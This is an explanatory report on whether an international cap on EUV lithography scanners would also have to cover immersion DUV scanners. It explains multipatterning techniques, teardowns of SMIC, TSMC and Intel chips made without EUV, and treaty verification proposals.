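# Would a Cap on EUV Lithography Also Have to Cover Immersion DUV Scanners?

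## What would an EUV cap limit, and why might older scanners undermine it?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The machines that do this are called scanners, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes every EUV scanner. That appeals to people who draft international agreements on artificial intelligence. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of advanced chips, and a few hundred huge machines are easier to count than millions of chips.

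An EUV cap would be an agreed limit on the number of EUV scanners, or on their total output, meant to restrict the production of advanced chips. No government has agreed to one. Whether a cap could work depends largely on immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, older machines that can make many of the same chips by printing the finest layers several times. Immersion scanners are cheaper than EUV scanners, and there are many more of them.

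### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or fab, coats a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, with a light-sensitive film. The design for each level of the chip is held on a plate called a mask. The scanner projects this pattern onto a small rectangle of the wafer, then shifts the wafer and repeats until copies cover it. Other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath and lay down the next material.

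An exposure, or pass, is one printing of one mask across the wafer. A layer is one patterned level of the finished chip. Most layers need a single exposure, but the densest may need two to four if the scanner cannot print such fine lines at once. The dispute over older scanners is mostly about those extra exposures. A modern 7nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers are critical, meaning dense enough that they may need more than one exposure, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a case for tighter export controls from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

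Fabs state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin to process each month. Some chips on each wafer fail, and the yield is the share that work.

Process names such as "7nm", "5nm" and "3nm" are labels for successive generations, not measurements. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) gives pitches of 28 to 36 nm for the metal lines in the "3nm" process of the Belgian research institute imec. (Pitch is the distance from one line to the next identical line.) "7nm-class" therefore means about as dense as the 7nm process introduced in 2018 by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A treaty clause that identifies a process by name leaves the parties room to argue about what it covers.

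### Two kinds of scanner

An EUV scanner makes its light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. An immersion scanner uses laser light of a much longer wavelength and ordinary lenses, with a layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Because its light has a shorter wavelength, an EUV scanner can print in one exposure patterns that the older machine needs several exposures to print.

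The table's prices and its figure for ASML's share of the immersion market come from the American Enterprise Institute. Its speeds and shipments come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

| | EUV scanner | Immersion DUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 13.5 nm | 193 nm |
| Price | $150–400 million | roughly $55–80 million |
| Speed of a recent model | 195 wafers an hour | 295 wafers an hour |
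| Makers | ASML alone | ASML, with 90% of shipments, and rivals |
| ASML shipments in 2025 | 48 | 131 |

The immersion price is an average based on the American Enterprise Institute's estimate that about 90 machines were worth $5–7 billion. A separate Tom's Hardware article counts three companies that can build some type of advanced DUV machine, so ASML has a strong position in the older technology but not a monopoly.

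Any fab with EUV scanners also has immersion scanners, because advanced chips need both. Tom's Hardware notes that even on a TSMC 3nm chip, EUV prints only the critical layers, and immersion scanners print most of the rest. DUV machines also print older chips for cars and industrial equipment. An EUV scanner is good evidence that a fab makes advanced chips, but an immersion scanner isn't, because fabs use immersion for almost every kind of chip.

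### The reasoning behind a cap

The case for a cap starts with how few EUV scanners and buyers there are. ASML shipped 48 of the machines in 2025, to a handful of customers. They are also hard to move secretly, since the newest type weighs 150 tonnes, travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

Inspectors could also use the number of lithography machines in a fab to bound the number of chips it can make, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A scanner that prints 195 wafers an hour without stopping makes about 1.7 million exposures a year. If each wafer of AI chips needed 20 EUV exposures, a number chosen for illustration, the machine could process at most about 85,000 wafers a year, or some 7,000 wafer starts a month. Real scanners stop for maintenance, so the true figure is lower, but the estimate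 still works as an upper limit.

A cap that counts only machines would also weaken as scanners get faster. ASML's older NXE:3600D prints 160 wafers an hour. Its successor prints 195, or 230 after an upgrade, and the company plans to reach 400 or more in the 2030s. A hundred machines running at 400 wafers an hour would print as many as 250 NXE:3600Ds. A lasting cap would have to limit total output, or at least give faster machines more weight.

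Another argument for acting on equipment is that AI chips go out of date within a few years, while the machines that make them can keep producing for much longer. A country that built up its chipmaking while in an agreement and then left would keep the benefit for years. This is why the fullest draft treaty on the subject is stricter about equipment than about chips.

### What published proposals contain

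That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large AI training runs and monitor AI chips. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

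Article II of the draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28nm process or a more advanced one, and lists lithography among the equipment for making AI chips. Under Article VI, sales of this equipment between parties need the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Sales to non-parties face a presumption of denial. The Council may also limit global annual AI chip production.

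This is close to an EUV cap, but the optional limit applies to chips, and the draft sets no ceiling on scanners of any kind. EUV appears only in the commentary, where Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring might begin with high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor), processor fabrication and the later stages of assembly, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". Neither DUV nor immersion appears in the text.

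The general word "lithography" covers older scanners, but the draft classifies them by use. An immersion scanner on an AI chip line counts as equipment for AI chips, while the same machine in a fab that makes phone chips counts as non-AI equipment, which Article VI lets parties sell to each other without restriction. China, as a party, could therefore keep buying immersion scanners for ordinary chips and later use them to make AI chips. To prevent this, the draft would have inspectors monitor every plant that makes AI chips or potentially could, and would stop AI chip production wherever monitoring proved impossible. Inspectors would have many plants to monitor if repeated printing on immersion scanners is good enough to make AI chips.

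The withdrawal clause also requires a state that leaves the agreement to surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, which would include many immersion scanners if the threshold were 28nm. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that the state had complied without already having a list of its machines.

Other proposals cover equipment less fully. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds export controls on chipmaking equipment in only two: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Both would also cap chip production, and the Compute Pause Button includes tracking of critical equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies mainly on tracking the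 chips themselves, which is an alternative to controlling scanners.

When this literature singles out a machine, it is usually the EUV scanner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite ASML's EUV monopoly as one reason chip production is easy to monitor. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) uses EUV machines as its example of equipment to restrict. Wasil and colleagues name EUV when they explain how inspectors could tell what a fab is able to make, but they do not discuss what a fab might make without it. The earliest and most general of these texts, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), sketches a hypothetical scheme in which suppliers and fabs would account for their "cutting-edge chip-making machines" and inspectors would look for undeclared ones. Whether an immersion scanner counts as cutting-edge depends on how its owner uses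 it.

*You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026) describes an opinion piece by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten in the Dutch daily *De Volkskrant*. They want ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their proposal would restrict who can buy the machines without limiting how many are sold, but like a cap, it assumes that control of the best scanners brings control of the best chips.

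### How a cap would leak

An EUV cap fails to the extent that other machines can make the chips it is meant to limit. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has already sold 7nm-class chips that it made without EUV, so the dispute is about how many such chips can be made this way.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens restrictions on advanced lithography to those on nuclear enrichment and reprocessing technology, while calling the parallel imperfect. Enrichment can supply uranium for a bomb and reprocessing can supply plutonium, so controlling enrichment alone would have left the plutonium route open. An EUV cap that ignored immersion scanners might have the same gap, unless making advanced chips with them turned out to be so slow and wasteful that it hardly mattered.

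Most of the evidence on that point comes from export controls, which deny EUV scanners to China but leave everyone else free to buy them, so only Chinese firms have had a strong reason to make do with immersion. A cap would bind all its parties, so TSMC, Samsung and Intel would also have a reason to move work onto immersion scanners once they reached the limit. They have more experience and better supporting equipment than SMIC, so the Chinese record may understate how much substitution a cap would cause. However, an agreement strong enough to cap EUV would probably also put inspectors in the fabs, which export controls do not.

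### What it would mean to cover immersion scanners

"Covering" immersion scanners could mean limiting their number. This would be by far the most disruptive option, because the same machines print most layers of every advanced chip and also make chips for the car industry. A limit tight enough to constrain AI chips could easily cause shortages elsewhere.

Covering immersion scanners could also mean registering them without limiting their number. Owners would declare each scanner's model, serial number and location, and would report sales and moves. Scher and colleagues propose a similar register for large clusters of AI chips, updated at least every 90 days. With a scanner register, the parties would know how much capacity exists and where, and they would see if a fab had gathered far more immersion scanners than its declared products needed. They would still not know what any given scanner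 had recently printed.

Finding that out means monitoring how the machines are used, through inspectors, cameras or data from the machines themselves. Baker's hypothetical scheme includes instruments on the production line. Monitoring intrudes further into trade secrets than a register does. Both monitoring and a limit on numbers need a register first, since nobody can monitor or count machines they don't know about. An agreement could monitor only the fabs that looked capable of making AI chips and rely on the register for the rest.

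Which of these a cap would need, if any, depends on a few quantities. The substitution ratio is the number of immersion scanners needed to do the work of one EUV scanner. Fleet size is the number of immersion scanners that someone could actually divert, which is smaller than the installed base (all the machines now in factories), because most of them have other work to do. Computing power per wafer depends on the design of the chips and on the yield. Together they give a rough estimate of the leak:

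*computing power made outside the cap each year = (immersion scanners available ÷ substitution ratio) × wafers per EUV scanner per year × computing power per wafer*

As an invented example, if a country has 400 spare immersion scanners and needs four to replace one EUV scanner, it has the equivalent of 100 EUV scanners. If the extra exposures also halve the yield, it has the equivalent of 50. That would severely undermine an agreement that capped EUV scanners at 60, but would be a minor problem if the cap were 1,000. The formula leaves out cost, which determines whether anyone would use immersion scanners this way. A company that has to sell chips at a profit may well refuse, but a government that wants AI chips badly enough may pay several times the normal price.

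## How does an immersion scanner print features finer than it can resolve?

The substitution ratio depends first on how many extra exposures an immersion scanner has to make. That number varies a good deal between layers and is often lower than the names of the techniques suggest. The most effective way to make very fine lines uses the scanner only once, and machines that deposit and etch thin films do the rest.

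### The limit on a single exposure

A lens can reproduce a pattern only if it collects enough of the light that the pattern scatters. Finer patterns scatter light at wider angles. Past a certain angle the lens misses it, and the lines blur into an even grey. Engineers express this limit with the Rayleigh criterion, which for a repeating pattern of lines reads:

*smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

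The half-pitch is half the pitch, which is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the light-sensitive film and how the scanner illuminates the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

The best immersion scanners have a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With 193 nm light, the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, which is a pitch of about 72 nm. A standard EUV scanner has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33, so its smallest half-pitch is about 10 nm, a pitch of about 20 nm. Its limit is lower because its wavelength is 14 times shorter, even though its mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light.

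Fabs stay some way above these limits, because close to them a slight error in focus or brightness ruins the image. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) reported that the XT:1950i, an immersion scanner ASML announced that year, had a resolution of 38 nm, which is a pitch of 76 nm and a k1 of about 0.27. A patent application from SMIC, *Fabrication Methods of Semiconductor Structures* (2026), gives a minimum pitch of about 80 nm for one immersion exposure. The minimum pitch has hardly changed in eighteen years because the wavelength and the numerical aperture have not changed. Newer immersion scanners are faster and place their patterns more accurately, but old ones print lines almost as fine.

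EUV also falls short of its theoretical limit. The trade site SemiWiki expects fabs to split EUV layers between two exposures once the pitch drops below about 34 nm, because random variation in the printed lines becomes too large.

TSMC's 7nm process has a minimum metal pitch of 40 nm and its 5nm process has one of 28 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. Both are far below what an immersion scanner can print in a single exposure. But the Rayleigh criterion limits only how close together the lines of one exposure can be. A fab can still etch a printed line thinner or add more lines between the printed ones afterwards, which is called multipatterning.

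### Splitting a layer between two masks

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). The designer splits a layer's lines between two masks, alternating from one line to the next. The scanner prints the first mask at a pitch of, say, 80 nm, and the fab etches those lines into a hard film on the wafer. The fab then coats the wafer again, prints the second mask so that its lines fall midway between the first set, and etches again. The combined lines have a pitch of 40 nm.

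An immersion scanner prints features finer than it can resolve by using two exposures. A fab can use three or four masks, but according to SemiWiki, chipmakers no longer favour this for pitches below half the original.

The main weakness of LELE is overlay, the error in placing one exposure on top of another. Suppose the finished lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 23 and 17 nm. Metal lines that sit too close together can leak current or short-circuit. ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion scanner from 2022, has an overlay of only 1.5 nm, but older scanners have larger errors.

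The two exposures can also differ in brightness and focus, which makes one set of lines wider than the other. *Process Variability* gives the example of a six-transistor memory cell in which each exposure prints three of the transistors. An error in one exposure changes only three of them, so the halves of the cell no longer match.

### Growing new lines on the sides of old ones

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the second exposure. It uses the printed lines as a temporary scaffold:

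1. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and the fab etches them into a sacrificial material such as amorphous silicon. These are the core lines, or mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the cores, and the floor between them, with a thin film of very even thickness.
3. An etching machine that cuts straight down strips the film from the tops of the cores and from the floor. The film on the side walls survives. These remaining strips are the spacers.
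4. A chemical that attacks the cores but not the spacers removes the cores. Two thin spacers now stand where there was one core line.
5. The fab etches the spacer pattern into the material underneath.

The wafer has been through the scanner only once, but it now has twice as many lines as the scanner printed. The thickness of the film sets the width of each spacer, and fabs can control film thickness much more finely than they can print. The method is "self-aligned" because both spacers grow on the same core, so no second exposure has to be lined up with the first. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) halves a printed pitch of 76–80 nm to 38–40 nm.

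Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle. The fab etches the pattern of the first spacers into a second layer of core material, grows new spacers on the sides of those lines, and removes the cores again. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019) describes test patterns printed at a pitch of 128 nm and reduced to 32 nm. The widths in the table were chosen for this report to give an even grid with those pitches.

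| Stage | Line width | Gap | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed core lines | 48 nm | 80 nm | 128 nm |
| First spacers, after removal of the cores | 16 nm | 48 nm | 64 nm |
| Second spacers, after removal of the second cores | 16 nm | 16 nm | 32 nm |

An immersion scanner can't print the final grid directly, because that would require a k1 of 0.11, but it can comfortably print at a 128 nm pitch, which requires a k1 of only 0.45. SMIC appears to use the same sequence in production. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) infers from cross-sections of a recent Huawei phone chip made by SMIC that the chip's transistor fins began as a 128 nm pattern.

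SAQP can go even finer, reaching a pitch of 19 nm when it starts from a pattern close to the scanner's practical limit, according to the patterning analyst chentfred in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. Chip researchers still treat SAQP as an alternative to EUV. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026), for example, includes the choice of patterning method as a variable in its search for the best design of a metal layer with a pitch of 24 to 34 nm.

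Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) needs only one exposure to form its lines. The imec paper *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes SAQP as one lithography step with additional deposition and etch steps. SemiAnalysis, in its article on lithography restrictions, mistakenly took SAQP to mean that a fab has to align four layers of lithography. Anyone who counts four exposures for every SAQP layer will overestimate the scanner time for the most regular layers, and so overestimate how effective a cap on EUV alone would be.

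According to the same SemiAnalysis article, a dry scanner, which uses 193 nm light without the water and has a numerical aperture of about 0.93, could also produce the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7nm process. It would print at a 160 nm pitch, which needs a k1 of 0.385, and rely on SAQP to reach 40 nm. SemiAnalysis expects this to cost more than using immersion. At least for simple lines at this pitch, the barrier to using dry scanners instead of immersion is therefore mostly economic, and a government that cared little about cost might use them.

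### Cutting the grid into wiring

SADP and SAQP produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs short pieces of wire that start and stop in particular places. The spacers also wrap around the ends of each core, leaving closed loops. The fab shortens the lines and opens the loops with cut masks, whose openings mark where to remove a piece of line. A block mask has much the same effect by covering a spot so that the etching machine can't make a line there. Each of these masks requires another exposure.

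The openings must also satisfy the Rayleigh criterion, so a dense layer may need several cut masks. SemiWiki assumes that breaks in the same wire can be as close as two pitches apart. At a 24 nm pitch, that is 48 nm, too close for one immersion exposure, so the fab must divide the breaks between two masks. If it also cuts odd-numbered and even-numbered lines separately, which allows larger placement errors, it needs four. The mask for the core lines brings the total to five exposures. chentfred arrives at the same maximum for an SAQP metal layer at SMIC.

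At 40 nm the breaks are 80 nm apart, so one mask for each set of lines is enough. The approximate counts for a metal layer are as follows.

| Scheme | Finest pitch with immersion | Exposures for the lines | Exposures for the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 76–80 nm | 1 | usually none |
| LELE | 38–40 nm | 2 | none to two |
| SADP | 38–40 nm | 1 | one or two |
| SAQP | 19–20 nm | 1 | up to four |

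A transistor's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry its current, are easier to print than this because they repeat regularly across large areas and need less elaborate cutting. The vertical connections between metal layers are harder because they are holes, and spacers, which make lines, help less with them. Where the holes are close together, the designer may have to divide them among several masks. SemiWiki cites Chinese research from 2023 that considered as many as six masks for one layer of a 5nm-class chip.

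EUV sometimes needs more than one exposure too. SemiWiki argues that even at a 40 nm pitch, an EUV scanner needs a separate exposure for the cuts, because the gaps between line ends are too small to print well in the same exposure as the lines. If so, the fair comparison for a dense metal layer is several immersion exposures against two EUV exposures.

Fabs can also combine the two technologies. imec developed a process for 5nm-class wiring that makes the lines by SAQP and uses EUV for the block masks that cut them. A fab that had reached its limit under an EUV cap could do the same. It would make the lines on its immersion scanners, which takes only one exposure, and keep its EUV scanners for the cuts, where each EUV exposure may replace several immersion exposures. This would let it make more chips per EUV scanner.

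### Where the method runs into trouble

Spacers remove the overlay problem between neighbouring lines, but cutting the lines brings it back. On the 32 nm grid above, a cut has to sever a line 16 nm wide without damaging its neighbours, which begin 16 nm away on either side. An opening 32 nm wide leaves 8 nm of margin each way. That is about five times an overlay of 1.5 nm, but the margin also has to cover errors in the size and shape of the opening and in the position of the line itself.

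Fabs can increase the margin for cuts by making alternate lines from different materials, so that the chemical that removes one does not remove the other. A cut can then overlap a neighbouring line without damaging it, and a wider opening increases the margin on this grid to 24 nm. This method requires a separate set of cut masks for each material.

Overlay error can also change the width of a line. In some SADP layouts, a spacer sets one edge of a line, and a second mask, the trim mask, sets the other. If the trim mask shifts, the line becomes wider or narrower, as *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) explains. Designers can reduce the problem by having spacers define as many edges as possible, but this further limits the layouts they can use.

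Errors in the cores and spacers cause a different defect, called pitch walk, in which the distances between lines become uneven. In the example above, suppose the scanner prints the core lines 50 nm wide instead of 48. After both rounds of spacers, the gaps inside the former cores are 18 nm wide and those between the former cores are 14 nm, so a 2 nm error has produced a 4 nm difference. A first spacer that is too thick also shifts the pattern, because its thickness sets the width of the remaining gaps.

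The tolerances are tight. Semiconductor Digest reports that imec specified a width of 7 nm, uniform to within 0.5 nm, for fins at pitches of 18 to 24 nm. Uneven gaps also make the next etch uneven, so the error carries forward. Ahmad and Wagner found wires in the Huawei chip that alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm in width, a variation they associate with SAQP. The chip works and is on sale, so this much variation is evidently tolerable in a phone processor.

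Each round of spacers adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and each cut mask adds a full cycle of coating, exposure, development and etching. Any of these steps can introduce defects. The added steps also change which machines limit a fab's output. A fab that moves to self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) needs many more deposition and etching machines, even where the lines need no extra scanner time, so a count of its scanners may overstate how many advanced chips it can make.

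### SMIC's attempt to loosen the layout

SAQP suits fins better than metal wiring because its lines come in groups with nearly fixed widths and spacings, while wiring has to vary from one part of a chip to another. According to SMIC's patent application, SAQP lines don't match the usual wiring of on-chip memory, and the process tends to fill an area with the densest possible set of lines, including some that the circuit does not need. These extra lines add capacitance, which slows signals and wastes power, and removing them normally takes another mask.

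SMIC first filed the application in China in October 2024, and the American version appeared in April 2026. It describes a chip divided into zones. In the dense zone, which holds the logic, SAQP makes lines with a pitch of 24 to 38 nm. In the looser zone, a method related to LELE makes lines with a pitch of 38 to 200 nm. This method also uses two exposures, but a spacer sets the gap between neighbouring lines, so overlay errors no longer alter it. The designer can still choose different widths and spacings. *Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures* (2026), a nearly identical application published the same day, describes an example chip in which compact logic cells at a pitch of about 30 nm use SAQP, while larger logic cells at about 40 nm and memory and input-output circuits above 50 nm use the two-exposure method.

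SMIC combines two patterning methods on one layer without the extra masks this would normally require, because some masks serve two purposes. As chentfred explains, the first mask prints the core lines in the dense zone, and the second prints the first set of lines in the looser zone. The third prints the second set there and also uncovers selected spots in the dense zone. The fab fires ions into those spots, which hardens the material so that the later etch leaves it in place. No line forms there, so removing the redundant lines doesn't take a separate mask. The fourth and fifth masks make cuts and blocks in both zones, bringing the total to five, the same maximum as for SAQP alone.

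The method saves scanner time by needing fewer exposures. If it works in production, SMIC could make more flexible wiring at a 24 nm pitch without using more immersion capacity than plain SAQP. chentfred calculates that this pitch would allow logic cells 156 nm high, within the range of TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes, but expects fewer transistors per square millimetre because the looser zones take up space. He also thinks a simpler sequence without the ion step could achieve the same result, and suspects that SMIC left that sequence out of its patent application because it was too ordinary to patent. The application is good evidence of the problem SMIC is trying to solve, but much weaker evidence that SMIC can make such chips in quantity.

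## Which advanced chips have been made without EUV?

Since 2018, TSMC, Intel and SMIC have all sold chips of roughly 7nm-class density that they printed entirely with DUV light, and chips on sale are firmer evidence than a patent application.

### TSMC's 7nm process

In 2018, immersion lithography was the normal way to make the world's most advanced chips. TSMC began volume production of N7, its first 7nm process, in April of that year, and a news report from the time describes N7 as a DUV process (Shilov, 2018, *TSMC*). *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports that TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i scanner to reach more than 100,000 N7 wafers a month at very high yields.

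Some of those wafers became AI chips. NVIDIA says the processor in its A100 accelerator is made on N7. It has 54.2 billion transistors and an area of 826 mm², close to the largest a scanner can print at once. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s. Roughly 60 chips of this size fit on a wafer, so even if half of them failed, 24,000 good ones would take only about 800 wafers, or some six hours of production at TSMC's rate. An EUV cap would not have limited the supply of processors for GPT-4.

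TSMC brought in EUV gradually. Shilov reported that its N7+ process of 2019 used EUV on four layers, mostly to speed up production and to learn how to run the machines. TSMC (2019) announced that N7+ was 15–20% denser than N7, with similar yields. EUV improved chips at this level but was not necessary to make them. TSMC planned the next generation, N5, with EUV on up to 14 layers, and no company is known to have sold a chip of N5's density made without EUV.

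### Intel's 10nm process

Intel also relied on DUV for its 10nm process, whose later versions it renamed Intel 7, and had far more trouble. In 2018 the chip-analysis company TechInsights took apart the first product, a laptop processor. Its *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) gives a density of 100.8 million transistors per mm² and a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm, so Intel's 10nm was at least as dense as TSMC's 7nm despite its name. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*, Intel used quadruple patterning for the transistor fins and two metal layers, and double patterning for the gates and the next few metal layers.

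In April 2018 Intel delayed mass production of its 10 nm chips until 2019 because too few of them worked. AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* reports that Intel blamed the chips' high density and the heavy multipatterning needed to achieve it. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, said some features needed up to six exposures, a number that presumably includes cuts as well as lines. He admitted that Intel "bit off a little too much on this thing". Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* explains that Intel had tried to increase density by a factor of 2.7 in one generation, when the industry usually managed 1.5 to 2.

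Multipatterning can't be blamed for the whole delay, because Intel was also introducing cobalt wiring and a new position for the transistor contacts, either of which could have lowered yields. But a comparison with TSMC suggests that multipatterning contributed. Both companies had the same kind of scanner. TSMC stopped at a metal pitch of 40 nm, which is about the limit of double patterning, while Intel went to 36 nm, which is beyond that limit. TSMC reached high volume first.

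### SMIC's first two 7nm processes

SMIC's N+1 process came to light in 2022, when TechInsights analysed a Bitcoin-mining chip. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, put its density at 89 million transistors per mm², very similar to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Jones accepted that SMIC might have adopted some elements from TSMC, which some commentators thought it had copied, but the dimensions were quite different. Compared with TSMC's older 10nm process, the gates and the second metal layer had the same pitches and the fins were further apart. SMIC made up for these wider pitches, which are easier to print, with shorter logic cells and smaller gaps between neighbouring cells.

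SMIC's N+1 Bitcoin miner was a small, repetitive chip, so it didn't show whether SMIC could make complicated ones. The Kirin 9000S, a processor Huawei designed for its Mate 60 Pro phone, showed in 2023 that it could. TechInsights confirmed that SMIC had made the processor on N+2, its second-generation 7nm process. James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had already made 7nm chips without EUV, although production takes longer that way and yields are probably lower. Reporters treated the Kirin 9000S as a shock because they assumed that 7nm required EUV.

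Patel and colleagues could judge SMIC's N+2 process directly because the Kirin 9000S and a 2022 Qualcomm chip contain the same small processor core, the Arm A510. Samsung made the Qualcomm chip on 4LPX, a nominally more advanced process that uses EUV, yet the two cores had about the same speed and power consumption. This is partly because Samsung's process was performing poorly, but it still shows that multipatterning did not make SMIC's transistors noticeably worse.

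### The N+3 teardown

SMIC's most advanced known process is N+3. TechInsights identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, and judged it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner published the most detailed free account in June 2026.

They first photographed the whole chip, about 140 mm², to measure its main blocks. They then cut very thin slices through the logic and the memory and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope, which passes a beam of electrons through the sample. They sliced in two directions because alternate metal layers run at right angles to each other. Most of the close-up images cover only 300 to 600 nm of the chip. One slice missed the graphics logic and cut into the memory beside it. It looked like very strange graphics logic until a chemical analysis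 revealed the mistake.

For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 is a denser version of N7 and uses some EUV. They calculated density from the sizes of two common circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%. By this measure, N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per mm² and N6 has 107.7 million. If N6 is 18% denser than N7, as TSMC states, N+3 is about 24% denser than N7, the process used for the A100.

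SMIC got slightly ahead of TSMC's N6 by making its logic cells 228 nm high instead of 240 nm. It helped that SMIC places each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, while N6 has it off to one side. The finest layers compare as follows, with patterning methods that Ahmad and Wagner inferred from the pitches and line widths:

| Layer | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | Patterning on N+3 | Pitch on TSMC N6 |
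|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30–32 nm | SAQP | 34 nm |
| Metal 0 (lowest) | 32.5 nm | SAQP | about 40 nm |
| Metal 1 | 38 nm | SADP | 57 nm |
| Metal 2 | 40 nm | SADP | about 40 nm |
| Metal 3 | 44 nm | too fine for one immersion exposure | about 40 nm |

SMIC needs quadruple patterning for metal 0 on N+3, while TSMC needs none for the metal layers of N6. From metal 4 upwards, the pitch on N+3 is at least 80 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. The extra patterning is therefore limited to the fins, gates, lowest four metal layers and the connections between them, perhaps a dozen layers in all.

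The Kirin 9030 Pro is about as fast as the best Android phones of three years earlier, but less efficient. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, making it more than five times as efficient. Newer rivals from Qualcomm and MediaTek are 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast in graphics tests. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to the process and partly to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old. Apple also uses TSMC processes much more advanced than N6, so these comparisons greatly overstate what a fab loses by making the same class of chip without EUV.

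### What a cross-section can and cannot show

An electron microscope can measure pitch to within about a nanometre and pick up traces of how a fab formed the lines, such as the alternating wire widths on metal 0. It can't identify the light used, because a finished line looks much the same whether it was printed with EUV or DUV, so Ahmad and Wagner did not try to say which layers of N6 TSMC had printed with EUV. The main evidence that SMIC uses only DUV is that it has been unable to buy an EUV scanner. Quadruple patterning on metal 0 is consistent with that, since a fab with EUV would have less reason to use it at 32.5 nm.

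A chip from a process with a 20% yield would look the same under a microscope as one from a process with a 90% yield, and its cross-section would not show how many wafers SMIC makes or what they cost. Tom's Hardware quoted Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges" on N+3, but he inferred this from the tight metal pitch and had no count of failed chips.

Reverse engineers can better estimate scanner time by working out how many masks a process uses. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which the company sells to subscribers, reconstructs the complete mask set for N+3, with the patterning method at each layer. A treaty body could commission the same kind of study of any chip on the open market without entering a fab. It would learn roughly how much scanner time each wafer needed, but not how many wafers the fab had processed.

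Pitch alone would be a poor legal definition of an advanced chip. N+3 has a finer metal 0 pitch than the 36 nm Intel uses in its Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A, its newest process. Yet N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells, because Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer and no longer needs such tight wires on the front. Pitch would also have understated how advanced N+1 was, since its pitches were similar to those of a 10nm process but its density was that of a 7nm one. Transistor density would be a better threshold if the parties agreed on how to calculate it.

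### Memory

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and manufacturers have made it without EUV too. It has been on the market since 2015, four years before TSMC announced the first commercial EUV process. More recently, the American company Micron made HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200 accelerator, without EUV.

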